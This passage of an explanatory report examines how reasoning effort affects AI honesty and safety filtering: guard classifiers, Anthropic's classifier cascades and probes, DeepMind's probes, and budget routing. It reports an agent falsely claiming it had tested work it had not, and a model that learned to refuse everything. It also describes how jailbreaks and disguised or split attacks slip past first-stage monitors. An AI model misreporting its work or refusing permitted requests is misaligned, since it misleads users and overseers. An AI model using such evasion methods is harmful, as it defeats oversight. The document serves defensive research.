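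The effect of reasoning effort also differs between dilemmas and unanswerable questions. Gemini 3 Flash was about equally honest in its advice at all three thinking levels, whereas s1.1 abstained less often on some problems as its reasoning budget grew. A company that tests one kind of honesty at a model's fastest setting therefore can't assume that the result applies to the other.

### Flattery and false reports of work

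Sycophancy, or flattery, is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a mistaken calculation or praising a weak essay. People seem to do something similar when rushed. In *Time Pressure Can Squeeze the Truth*, Pinker describes experiments by John Protzko and colleagues in which people were more likely to lie about themselves under time pressure. Protzko's explanation was that demanding a quick reply makes people give "the answer you want to hear". His team and independent laboratories replicated the finding five times.

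Models may not behave the same way. A model with time to check the user's calculation might find the mistake, but it might also use that time to build a better case for the user's answer. The results on moral dilemmas don't settle this, because honesty in those dilemmas cost money in a fictional story, while a flattering model responds to what its user seems to want.

Flattery is fairly easy to measure at different effort settings. A researcher can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's wrong opinion attached, and count how often the model switches to that opinion. The count should include only questions that the model answers correctly at every setting when asked neutrally. Otherwise, researchers could mistake better knowledge for greater honesty.

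Agents can also be dishonest about their own work. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes one case in which Claude said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not, and another in which it concluded that it had found a security flaw based on a test it hadn't run. Such claims would be especially dangerous in a service that limits computation to save time. Users can run a skipped check themselves if the agent admits skipping it, but they have little reason to if the agent reports it as done. A test of how effort affects honesty should therefore compare an agent's final report with a log of what it did.

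## How much computation does a separate harm detector need?

Besides training a model to refuse, many companies check prompts and answers with a separate classifier, which can delay the answer. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first is much slower. So far, this reasoning seems to add little accuracy, and it makes detection worse when false alarms have to be rare. The most efficient designs check every exchange using very little computation and run a heavier check on only a few per cent of them.

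### Why false alarms have to be rare

Most requests are harmless, so even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 80% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 80 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

A classifier usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks texts that score above a threshold it chooses. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms and more misses. Accuracy figures normally use a threshold of 0.5, which may produce far too many false alarms for a real service. A stricter measure, recall at a 1% false-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts the classifier still catches when the threshold is set so that it flags at most 1% of harmless ones.

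### Reasoning before the verdict

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested the same classifiers with and without reasoning. They calculated each score from the probabilities that the model gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as its next word, either immediately or after it had reasoned. One classifier was a version of Llama-3-8B that they had trained on examples of safety reasoning. The others were general models that they simply asked for a verdict. These are the results for five of the nine classifiers, averaged over public collections of prompts and responses:

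| Classifier | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

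With reasoning, the specially trained classifier was more accurate on average, but its false-positive rate was 15.3%, which hardly any service could accept. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only about a third as many harmful texts as it did without reasoning. Reasoning lowered recall at that rate for all nine classifiers and raised accuracy for seven of them, though often by very little.

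The study also tested hallucination detection, where the classifier judges whether a reference text supports an answer. Reasoning improved accuracy more on this task, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate still fell. For one specialised model, Lynx-8B, direct verdicts were also better at false-positive rates well below 1%.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. Without reasoning, many scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, including many of the wrong ones. With reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1, whether right or wrong. They also stopped the reasoning after each token to read the score. For a harmless request to script a short video about making money with AI tools, the score rose from 9% unsafe to 99% as the classifier wrote about scams and get-rich-quick schemes. Only an extremely high threshold would have let that request through.

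The average score of all the false alarms rose steadily during the reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harmless text counts as a false alarm only if its final score is high, so one would expect a rise in this group anyway.

Extreme scores alone also can't explain the loss. Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts. If reasoning pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept their order, a company could adjust the threshold and keep the same recall. Reasoning must therefore be moving some harmless texts above many harmful ones. The drift-diffusion model with feedback would predict something like this, because an early lean towards "unsafe" grows by itself, whether or not it is justified.

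Labelling errors in the test data may exaggerate the effect. In a test with 300 texts labelled harmless, the three with the highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. If those three are actually harmful, a classifier that correctly gives them high scores ends up with a higher threshold, which can lower its measured detection rate.

Reasoning did help on one hallucination test, about Covid research, where QwQ-32B produced few false alarms. Its recall at 1% was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from both modes gave a recall of 58.0% across the hallucination tests, compared with 51.8% for direct verdicts and 39.2% for reasoning. But averaging saves no time, because it requires both the reasoning and the direct verdict. Chegini and colleagues also told the classifiers to answer "unsafe" only if they were very certain. This improved the reasoning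 mode, but direct verdicts remained better overall.

### Guard models that reason

Several companies and research groups have built guard models that reason before every verdict. To find out whether the reasoning was responsible for their accuracy, Na trained the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to write reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Na compared them by F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful:

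F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The version with reasoning scored 81.35, compared with 81.42 for the version without it. In a second pair, built on T5, an older type of model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97. When Na had a reasoning guard redo its reasoning and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5% of texts. Ri and colleagues similarly found that refusals were mostly predictable before the reasoning began.

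Na then trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million weights that reads the whole text in one pass. It scored 82.90, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it detected 44.8% of harmful texts, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. These two detection rates are close to the 40.0% and 13.8% in Chegini and colleagues' experiment. This isn't a fully independent confirmation, because both studies used the same collection of training examples and LeanGuard has a different architecture from the reasoning guard.

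Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a guard that writes out its reasoning. That estimate counts a full pass over the input for every reasoning token, but servers normally store and reuse their work on earlier tokens, so the saving in total computation is probably smaller. The saving in time could still be large, because a guard has to write its reasoning tokens one after another.

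In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) take the opposite view, that guards with reasoning clearly outperform those without it. Their guard, CoLaGuard, scored 8.24 F1 points higher than Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta. But the two guards differ in training as well as reasoning, and Na's experiment was designed to remove such differences.

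CoLaGuard reasons without writing text. It passes its internal state directly from one step to the next, a method called latent reasoning. It matched GuardReasoner, a guard that writes its reasoning out, and was 12.9 times as fast. *RealGuard* (2026) reports an even larger gain in speed for its own latent-reasoning guard:

| Guard | F1 on requests | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B, no reasoning | 68.80 | 29 ms |
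| Roblox Guard 1.0, no reasoning | 79.85 | 244 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B, written reasoning | 80.98 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard 8B, latent reasoning | 82.82 | 57 ms |

A user who had to wait for GuardReasoner would notice the 0.8-second delay, especially in a spoken conversation, but few people would notice RealGuard's 57 milliseconds. Latent reasoning may therefore make delay almost irrelevant, even if the reasoning itself turns out to contribute little.

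A high F1 score doesn't show how a guard performs when false alarms have to be very rare. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) had an F1 score of 95.26 on XSTest, where it wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones. XSTest contains many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. To show how guards perform under stricter limits, developers could report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with the reasoning switched on and off.

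### Checking an answer while it streams

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a separate filter for especially dangerous requests, such as those about biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language about what is allowed, has models generate examples from them, and trains classifiers on the examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this filter reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

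This first system judged the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers could exploit this by spreading harmful content across innocent-looking parts, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both checks with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

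The exchange classifier first reads the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches while the model writes it. Streaming lets the user start reading before the answer is complete, which hides most of the delay. The system can stop the answer partway through, but it can't take back harmful text the user has already seen.

Checking more often also creates more chances for a false alarm, and a single flag ends the answer. Suppose a company wants to stop no more than one in 2,000 harmless answers, and each answer has 500 tokens. If the classifier checks at every token and its errors are independent, it can make only about one false flag per million tokens.

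The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the system it replaced. Testers recruited by Anthropic found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 jailbreak attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Anthropic reduced this cost with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those that the small one flags. The average cost per query is

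cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks, and p is the share of traffic that goes on to the second. In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 per query, then

cost = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of this computation because it runs on all traffic, even though it uses less computation per input than the second stage. Passing less traffic to the second stage would therefore save little. Even if the second stage never ran, the total would fall only to 0.33.

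On this arithmetic, the cascade uses 2.3 times less computation than running the large classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction, by a factor of 5.4, because they compare the cascade with their earlier exchange classifier. They had since moved to newer models and improved the engineering, and the updated large classifier already used 3 times less computation than the earlier one, without a cascade. Multiplying the two rounded factors gives a reduction of about 7, somewhat more than the reported 5.4.

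To go further, Anthropic needed a first stage that took much less computation, so it used a probe. The answering model computes its internal states anyway, so a probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

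A probe that runs during the answer has to handle text whose beginning is harmless and whose end is not. The training examples carry one label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the harmless beginning as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position t in the text a weight of

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score at that position, averaged over the last 16 tokens, τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the sum covers all positions s. The harmless beginning has a low score and so hardly affects the training. A confident false alarm has a high weight, so the training penalises it heavily. The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping an answer.

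The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict then depends on both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. With a nearly free first stage, the arithmetic gives a cost of about 0.055, or 7.9 times less than the 0.43 of the first cascade. This agrees well with the reported saving of roughly eight times. Cunningham and colleagues compare their four systems as follows:

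| System | Computation, earlier system = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the earlier system. Newer models and engineering account for a factor of about three in the fortyfold saving, so the cascade and the probe account for the remaining factor of roughly 13. The filter now adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run a large model such as Claude Opus 4.

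Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. If every exchange that the probe passed on had been refused, the refusal rate would have been 5.5%, more than a hundred times as high. The cascade's first stage can acceptably flag this many exchanges because a first flag leads only to another check.

Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But in the table, the earlier system refused 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The cascade of two classifiers refused even less traffic than the final system. The probe therefore mainly reduced computation, and the evidence on false alarms is less clear.

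The final system also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could easily be higher than that of the previous cascade. Expert testers outside the bounty programme eventually used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the previous cascade, which are jailbreaks that work on most dangerous questions in a subject.

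### Passing on only the uncertain cases

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model to classify. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, which sends everything suspicious to the second stage, this system also saves computation on obvious attacks.

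The researchers chose the thresholds using a weighted error rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a missed attack counted two and a half times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04% on the test data, and the probe they selected for further tests had an error of 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, did slightly worse than Flash, at 2.21%.

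When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either of them alone. A cascade that used about a fiftieth as much computation as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that this cascade saved nearly all the computation without a large loss of accuracy.

The two detectors have different strengths, which the single error figure hides:

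| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity prompts | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that develop over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 20.7% | 42.5% |

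The probe missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks, even though its overall error was 2.64%. That figure is not the share of attacks missed, and it stays low mainly because false alarms on ordinary traffic count so heavily in it.

A probe's design can matter more than the amount of computation it uses. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 100 tokens contributes about a nine-thousandth of the average. The selected probe, which takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3.0% of these attacks. Both probes use almost no computation compared with a language model.

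Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, so their probes can't catch harm that becomes apparent only in the response. Their findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but the researchers warn that the methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Harm that the first stage misses

In a cascade like Anthropic's, the second stage never sees an exchange that the first stage has cleared. The share of harmful exchanges that the whole system catches is therefore

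overall recall = share the first stage passes on × share of those the second stage catches.

If the first stage sends 95% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. In DeepMind's version, the first stage is a probe that can also flag prompts by itself, but the system still can't catch an attack that the probe confidently clears. The same limit applied to ChatGPT's routing of distressed users, which could help only those whose distress it detected.

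Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a cascade that starts with a filter for known patterns, followed by a lightweight classifier based on the words and phrases in a prompt. Prompts go on to a small neural network only if the classifier is uncertain. On familiar kinds of jailbreak, the classifier did about as well as models that need much more computation. But when it was trained on prompts from four collections and tested on five others, it confidently classified 72% of the attacks (2,307 of 3,196) as safe, so they never reached the neural network.

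The cascade's F1 on these unfamiliar attacks was 0.573, compared with 0.981 for its second stage, the neural network, alone. Because 97% of the test prompts were malicious, even flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. The neural network's precision and recall imply that it must have flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. The test clearly shows how much the first stage lowered F1, but not that the neural network would be usable alone.

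Passing uncertain cases to a second stage works only if the first stage tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Many words in the new attacks were missing from the lightweight first-stage classifier's training data, so it gave them almost no weight and classified the prompts as harmless. When Majhi and colleagues widened the range of scores that counted as uncertain, F1 rose from 0.478 to 0.573, but most of the confident mistakes still fell outside that range.

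Their cascade was also slower than the neural network it used as its second stage. On the unfamiliar attacks, the cascade took 42.8 milliseconds per prompt, while the network alone took 24.3. The cascade still cost about half as much, because its first stage, a cheap classifier, runs on ordinary processors. A cascade built to save money may therefore make users wait longer, unless its first stage is fast as well as cheap, as a probe is.

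A two-stage detector can miss fewer harmful exchanges if its first stage checks for something broader than harm. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, OpenAI's filter for biological risks first checks whether an exchange is about biology, then uses a classifier that needs more computation to judge whether it is dangerous. A biology question disguised to look innocent may still be recognisable as a biology question. However, the second stage must also process every harmless question about biology.

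Probes have a different weakness, since they can use only what the answering model has computed. If the model hasn't pieced together a harmful aim scattered over a long document, a probe may have nothing to detect. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B often failed to recognise such aims at low reasoning effort. Cutting the model's reasoning to save time could therefore weaken both the model's own refusal and the probe. A separate classifier that reads the whole exchange would be a more independent safeguard.

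A company can't easily measure how much harm the first stage misses by sampling its own traffic. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that the first stage clears 5% of those. Only about one cleared exchange in 200,000 is then harmful, so the company would have to recheck about two million cleared exchanges at random to find ten harmful ones. Testers who attack the system find misses much faster, but only of the kinds they think to try.

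## How should a reasoning budget be divided among queries of unequal risk?

A company that wants fast answers can still allow long reasoning on some queries. Cascades of classifiers already ration computation by running a heavy check only when a light one flags a problem, and a company could ration the answering model's reasoning in a similar way. It should allow more reasoning on queries where a mistake would be serious and extra reasoning is likely to prevent it. Routing by how serious a mistake would be has worked on software bugs, but the methods built for safety mostly route by difficulty.

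### When a computation is worth doing

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computation as a decision like any other. A computation is worth doing when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

value = expected loss if answering now − expected loss if answering after the computation − cost of the computation

If the computation couldn't change the answer, it has no benefit. Suppose that helping with a harmful request costs 50 units and refusing a harmless one costs 1. A model that has to answer immediately should choose the option with the smaller expected loss, and perfect reasoning would remove that loss:

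| Chance that the request is harmful | Expected loss from complying | Expected loss from refusing | Most that reasoning could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reasoning is most useful when the chance of harm is about 2%, because complying and refusing are about equally bad at that point. At 50% the model is more uncertain, but it should refuse unless reasoning shows the request to be harmless. A router that reserved long reasoning for the most uncertain requests would therefore give too little to requests that are probably harmless but would do serious harm if they were not.

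### Weight times gain

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, apply this idea to a fixed budget. They give each query x a consequence weight wₓ and try to minimise

total loss = Σ wₓ × (1 − chance of a correct answer to x)

Suppose that every query gets a cheap answer unless the company pays to upgrade it, and that all upgrades cost the same. If an upgrade raises the chance of a correct answer by the marginal gain Δₓ, it reduces the total loss by wₓ × Δₓ. The budget fixes the number of upgrades, so the only question is which queries get them. If the company upgraded one query and passed over another with a larger product, it could swap the two and reduce the loss at no extra cost. The best policy is therefore to rank queries by

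priority = consequence weight × marginal gain

and upgrade from the top, leaving out any query whose gain is not positive.

Suppose a company receives 80 hard maths queries, each with a weight of 1 and a gain of 0.30, and 20 dangerous queries, each with a weight of 50 and a gain of 0.10. It can upgrade 80 of these queries. Upgrading a maths query reduces loss by 0.3 units, and upgrading a dangerous one reduces it by 5.

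| How the company chooses | Dangerous queries upgraded | Maths queries upgraded | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By marginal gain alone | 0 | 80 | 24 |
| By weight × gain | 20 | 60 | 118 |
| By weight × gain, recognising half the dangerous queries | 10 | 70 | 71 |
| At random | 16 | 64 | 99 |

Ranking by gain alone saves the least because it gives every upgrade to the maths queries. The full rule saves nearly five times as much, and it doesn't need precise weights because the dangerous queries come first whenever their weight is above 3.

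If the company's router identifies only half of the dangerous queries, it does worse than random choice. The ten it misses appear to have little to gain from long reasoning, so they are upgraded last, whereas random choice would upgrade 80% of them. With these numbers, the router has to identify more than 80% of the dangerous queries to beat random choice. A weak risk detector is most useful when long reasoning is scarce. With only 20 upgrades available, the router that identifies half of the dangerous queries would save 53 units, compared with 25 for random choice.

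Real services have more than two levels of effort. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, handle this by putting a price λ on computation and choosing for each query the level b with the largest value of

chance of a correct answer at level b − λ × cost of level b

They prove that raising the penalty on reasoning never increases the total amount used, so a simple search finds the penalty that fits the budget. They weight all errors equally, but multiplying the first term by wₓ would account for the errors' consequences.

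GPT-OSS-120B's results on harmful aims that it had to infer show how this would work. With short prompts, the gain was 0.19 from low to medium reasoning effort and 0.01 from medium to high. With a weight of 50, these steps are worth 9.5 and 0.5 units. With prompts of 64,000 tokens, the same steps gained 0.28 and 0.23, so they are worth 14 and 11.5 units. If a step had to be worth at least 1 unit to be justified, the company should choose medium effort for the short prompts and high effort for the long ones.

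### Do models ration their own reasoning?

None of this would be necessary if models already reasoned longer when more was at stake. He et al. tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real bug reports. They rated each bug by the damage a wrong fix could do, with low ratings for mistakes in formatting or documentation and high ratings for silent data corruption, security holes and irreversible deletion.

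The length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning had almost no correlation with how consequential a bug was (0.002). Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned 20.5% longer on high-consequence bugs than on low-consequence ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini 31.4% longer, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.24. DeepSeek-R1 hit a limit of 24,000 tokens on 54% of the tasks, which left it little room to reason longer on the high-consequence ones.

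These models had to infer the stakes from the bug report. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (August 2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues stated the stakes explicitly, as point values on exam questions. They gave seven reasoning models maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models could skip questions or answer them in any order.

| Questions in the exam | Correlation of effort with position | Correlation of effort with point value |
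|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order and ran short of tokens towards the end. The correlation between effort on a question and its position in the exam averaged −0.34 over the three exam lengths. In the longest exams, the five smaller models wrote nothing on 51% of the questions. Telling the models to plan the budget spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct more of it to valuable questions.

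A chat model usually sees one user's request at a time, so it couldn't divide a company's whole reasoning budget among queries even if it were good at doing so. The exam results matter more for an agent that works through a list of tasks, or for a model that checks many documents in one go, because either might give very little thought to a dangerous item near the end.

### Routing by predicted consequence

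If models don't ration their reasoning well, the company deploying them can do it for them. A study by He and colleagues tested this using recorded results from 16 systems on the SWE-bench Lite bugs. The four weakest systems served as the cheap tier and the four strongest as the premium tier. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read each bug report and predicted how serious the consequences of a wrong fix would be. The quarter of bugs with the most serious predicted consequences went to the premium tier.

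| How the upgrades were chosen | Success on high-consequence bugs | Success on all bugs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| By predicted difficulty | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| By predicted consequence | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| By consequence, judged with the correct fix in view | 58.5% | 18.7% |

Compared with random choice, routing by predicted consequence fixed about 14 more of the 44 high-consequence bugs and about 13 fewer of the other 256. The total number of fixes hardly changed, but more of them were for bugs where failure would have done the most damage.

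He and colleagues also report that consequence routing reduced the weighted loss by 21.8%, but they compared it with an unusually weak baseline. That baseline sent the hardest bugs to the premium tier, and many of those were too hard for every system, so it did worse than all 1,000 random allocations they tried. Compared with the average random allocation, consequence routing reduced the loss by about 9%.

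The small model's predictions may also be less accurate than they appear. It identified 39 of the 44 high-consequence bugs, but the same model, given the correct fix, produced the reference labels, so the predictions and labels could share the same errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the predictions instead, it identified only 23, and the success rate on high-consequence bugs was 36.9%. The labels have some independent support, since maintainers copied the fix into older versions of their software for 42% of the high-consequence bugs and only 8% of the low-consequence ones, though this difference was weaker within individual projects.

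The router used consequence alone because He and colleagues could not predict marginal gain from the bug reports. Forecasts by two language models correlated with the true gain at between −0.07 and 0.05. With the true gains, which are known only afterwards, the full rule would have raised overall success to 27%. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the same results were used to choose the upgrades and to evaluate them. Predicting gain may be easier in other fields. Zhai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide how many answers DeepSeek-V3 should sample for each maths question before taking a majority vote. With an average of slightly under two samples per question, accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 51.7% for two samples on every question and 57.1% for the best allocation in hindsight.

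All these experiments used coding and maths problems, so none tested how models handle harmful requests. In He and colleagues' study, a high-consequence failure was a bad bug fix, and upgrading helped because the premium systems fixed 59% of those bugs while the cheap ones fixed 7%. Stronger models or longer reasoning may improve refusals much less. In a second experiment, He and colleagues used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave important bugs eight attempts instead of one. This again reduced the weighted loss, but allowing more thinking tokens brought no consistent improvement. Eight attempts help with code because tests can show which one works. No such test exists for a doubtful request, so the system would still have to recognise any harmful answer among the eight.

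### When to stop reasoning

A router sets the budget before the model starts. A company can instead let the model reason and stop it once further reasoning is unlikely to be worth the added time. Such stopping rules compare accumulated evidence with a threshold, as Wald's test does, and the threshold changes when some errors are more harmful than others.

If complying with a harmful request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a company should tolerate a chance of error 50 times smaller when its model complies than when it refuses. A company that accepts a 5% chance that a refusal is wrong should accept only a 0.1% chance that compliance is wrong, since 0.1% × 50 = 5% × 1.

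**Bayesian stopping.** Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, ask a model the same question repeatedly until they are sufficiently sure which answer it gives most often. With two possible answers, they stop when one of them leads by at least

log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p/(1 − p))

where δ is the tolerated chance of error and p is how often the model gives its more common answer. If p is 70%, a tolerance of 5% requires a lead of four and a tolerance of 0.1% requires a lead of nine. The system would thus refuse once refusals were four ahead but comply only once compliances were nine ahead. A request that the model tends to refuse would take about 10 samples on average, and one that it tends to answer about 21. The extra caution would therefore mostly delay harmless requests, which make up nearly all the traffic.

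The rarity of harmful requests can offset this. If 99% of requests are harmless and the model judges both kinds correctly 70% of the time, a system that accounted for the base rate would need a lead of only three to comply but nine to refuse.

Huang and colleagues' method finds the model's most consistent answer, which may be wrong. If the model complies with a disguised harmful request 70% of the time, more samples will only increase the system's confidence in complying.

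*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of rule to several models with different prices, speeds and accuracies, and names content moderation as one use. It shows that the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the tolerated error. Reducing α from 5% to 0.1% raises that logarithm from 3.0 to 6.9, so a fiftyfold stricter standard needs only about 2.3 times as much evidence. When α is very small, two models are nearly enough, one especially informative about violations and the other about acceptable cases. The system switches between them depending on which conclusion the evidence favors so far. But the theory assumes that every model is right more than half the time on both kinds of case, which could be false for well-disguised violations.

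**Conformal risk control.** *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model's confidence while it reasons. The method stops and accepts the answer when confidence passes an upper threshold, and gives up when confidence is below a lower threshold that rises as reasoning continues. Both thresholds are set using a sample of questions with known answers, so that the rates of wrong answers and of giving up too early on similar questions will very probably stay below limits that can be chosen separately. For a doubtful request, giving up could mean refusing. The upper threshold would then control harmful compliance and the lower one over-refusal.

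Strict limits on harmful compliance require a lot of test data. To show with 95% confidence that a system complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, a developer needs to test at least 59 harmful requests with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995.

The developer also has to measure errors on harmful requests separately, because these requests are too rare to affect the overall error rate much. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which a cheap model is right on 99% of queries but fails every question about a particular kind of drug interaction. The paper recommends setting a minimum quality for each important group of queries, or a fixed rule that sends all queries in that group to the strongest model.

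**E-processes.** Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid needing test data by treating the evidence as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that a signal, such as the stability of the model's answer, is above its recent trend. If the signal has no real tendency to rise above its trend, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the system checks. The system stops when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a tolerance of 5% and 1,000 for 0.1%. The stake can grow by at most half at each step, so reaching 20 takes at least 8 steps and reaching 1,000 takes at least 18.

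A second gambler bets on the signal falling, and the system gives up if that gambler's stake reaches its own limit. In tests on maths problems, the method was generally more accurate than Wang and colleagues' method for the same number of tokens. But the guarantee covers only false alarms about the signal. A model can stick to a wrong answer, and the small models that Ri and colleagues tested usually decided early whether to refuse. Stopping rules would save a lot of computation on such models, but they would rarely correct a bad first judgement.

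### Reasoning budgets built for safety

Several groups have trained models or classifiers to adjust their reasoning to the request. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, including some that looked dangerous. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the model's responses became very short, because refusing everything earned the full reward. A model trained on both kinds of prompt learned to reason longer on ambiguous ones, and it balanced safety and over-refusal better than models trained without reasoning or only on examples.

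RAPO, which had mixed results in Ri and colleagues' tests, sets the amount of safety reasoning more directly. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, sort prompts into three levels: explicit requests, indirect ones such as role-play, and complex ones that involve code, ciphers or several steps. A judge model rewards safety reasoning whose detail matches the level. The researchers also reward the right outcome, which means refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. They tested the two rewards separately on Qwen3-1.7B:

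| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Examples of safety reasoning only | 36.1% |
| Examples, then reward for matching the level | 34.4% |
| Examples, then reward for the right outcome | 22.3% |
| Examples, then both rewards | 15.8% |

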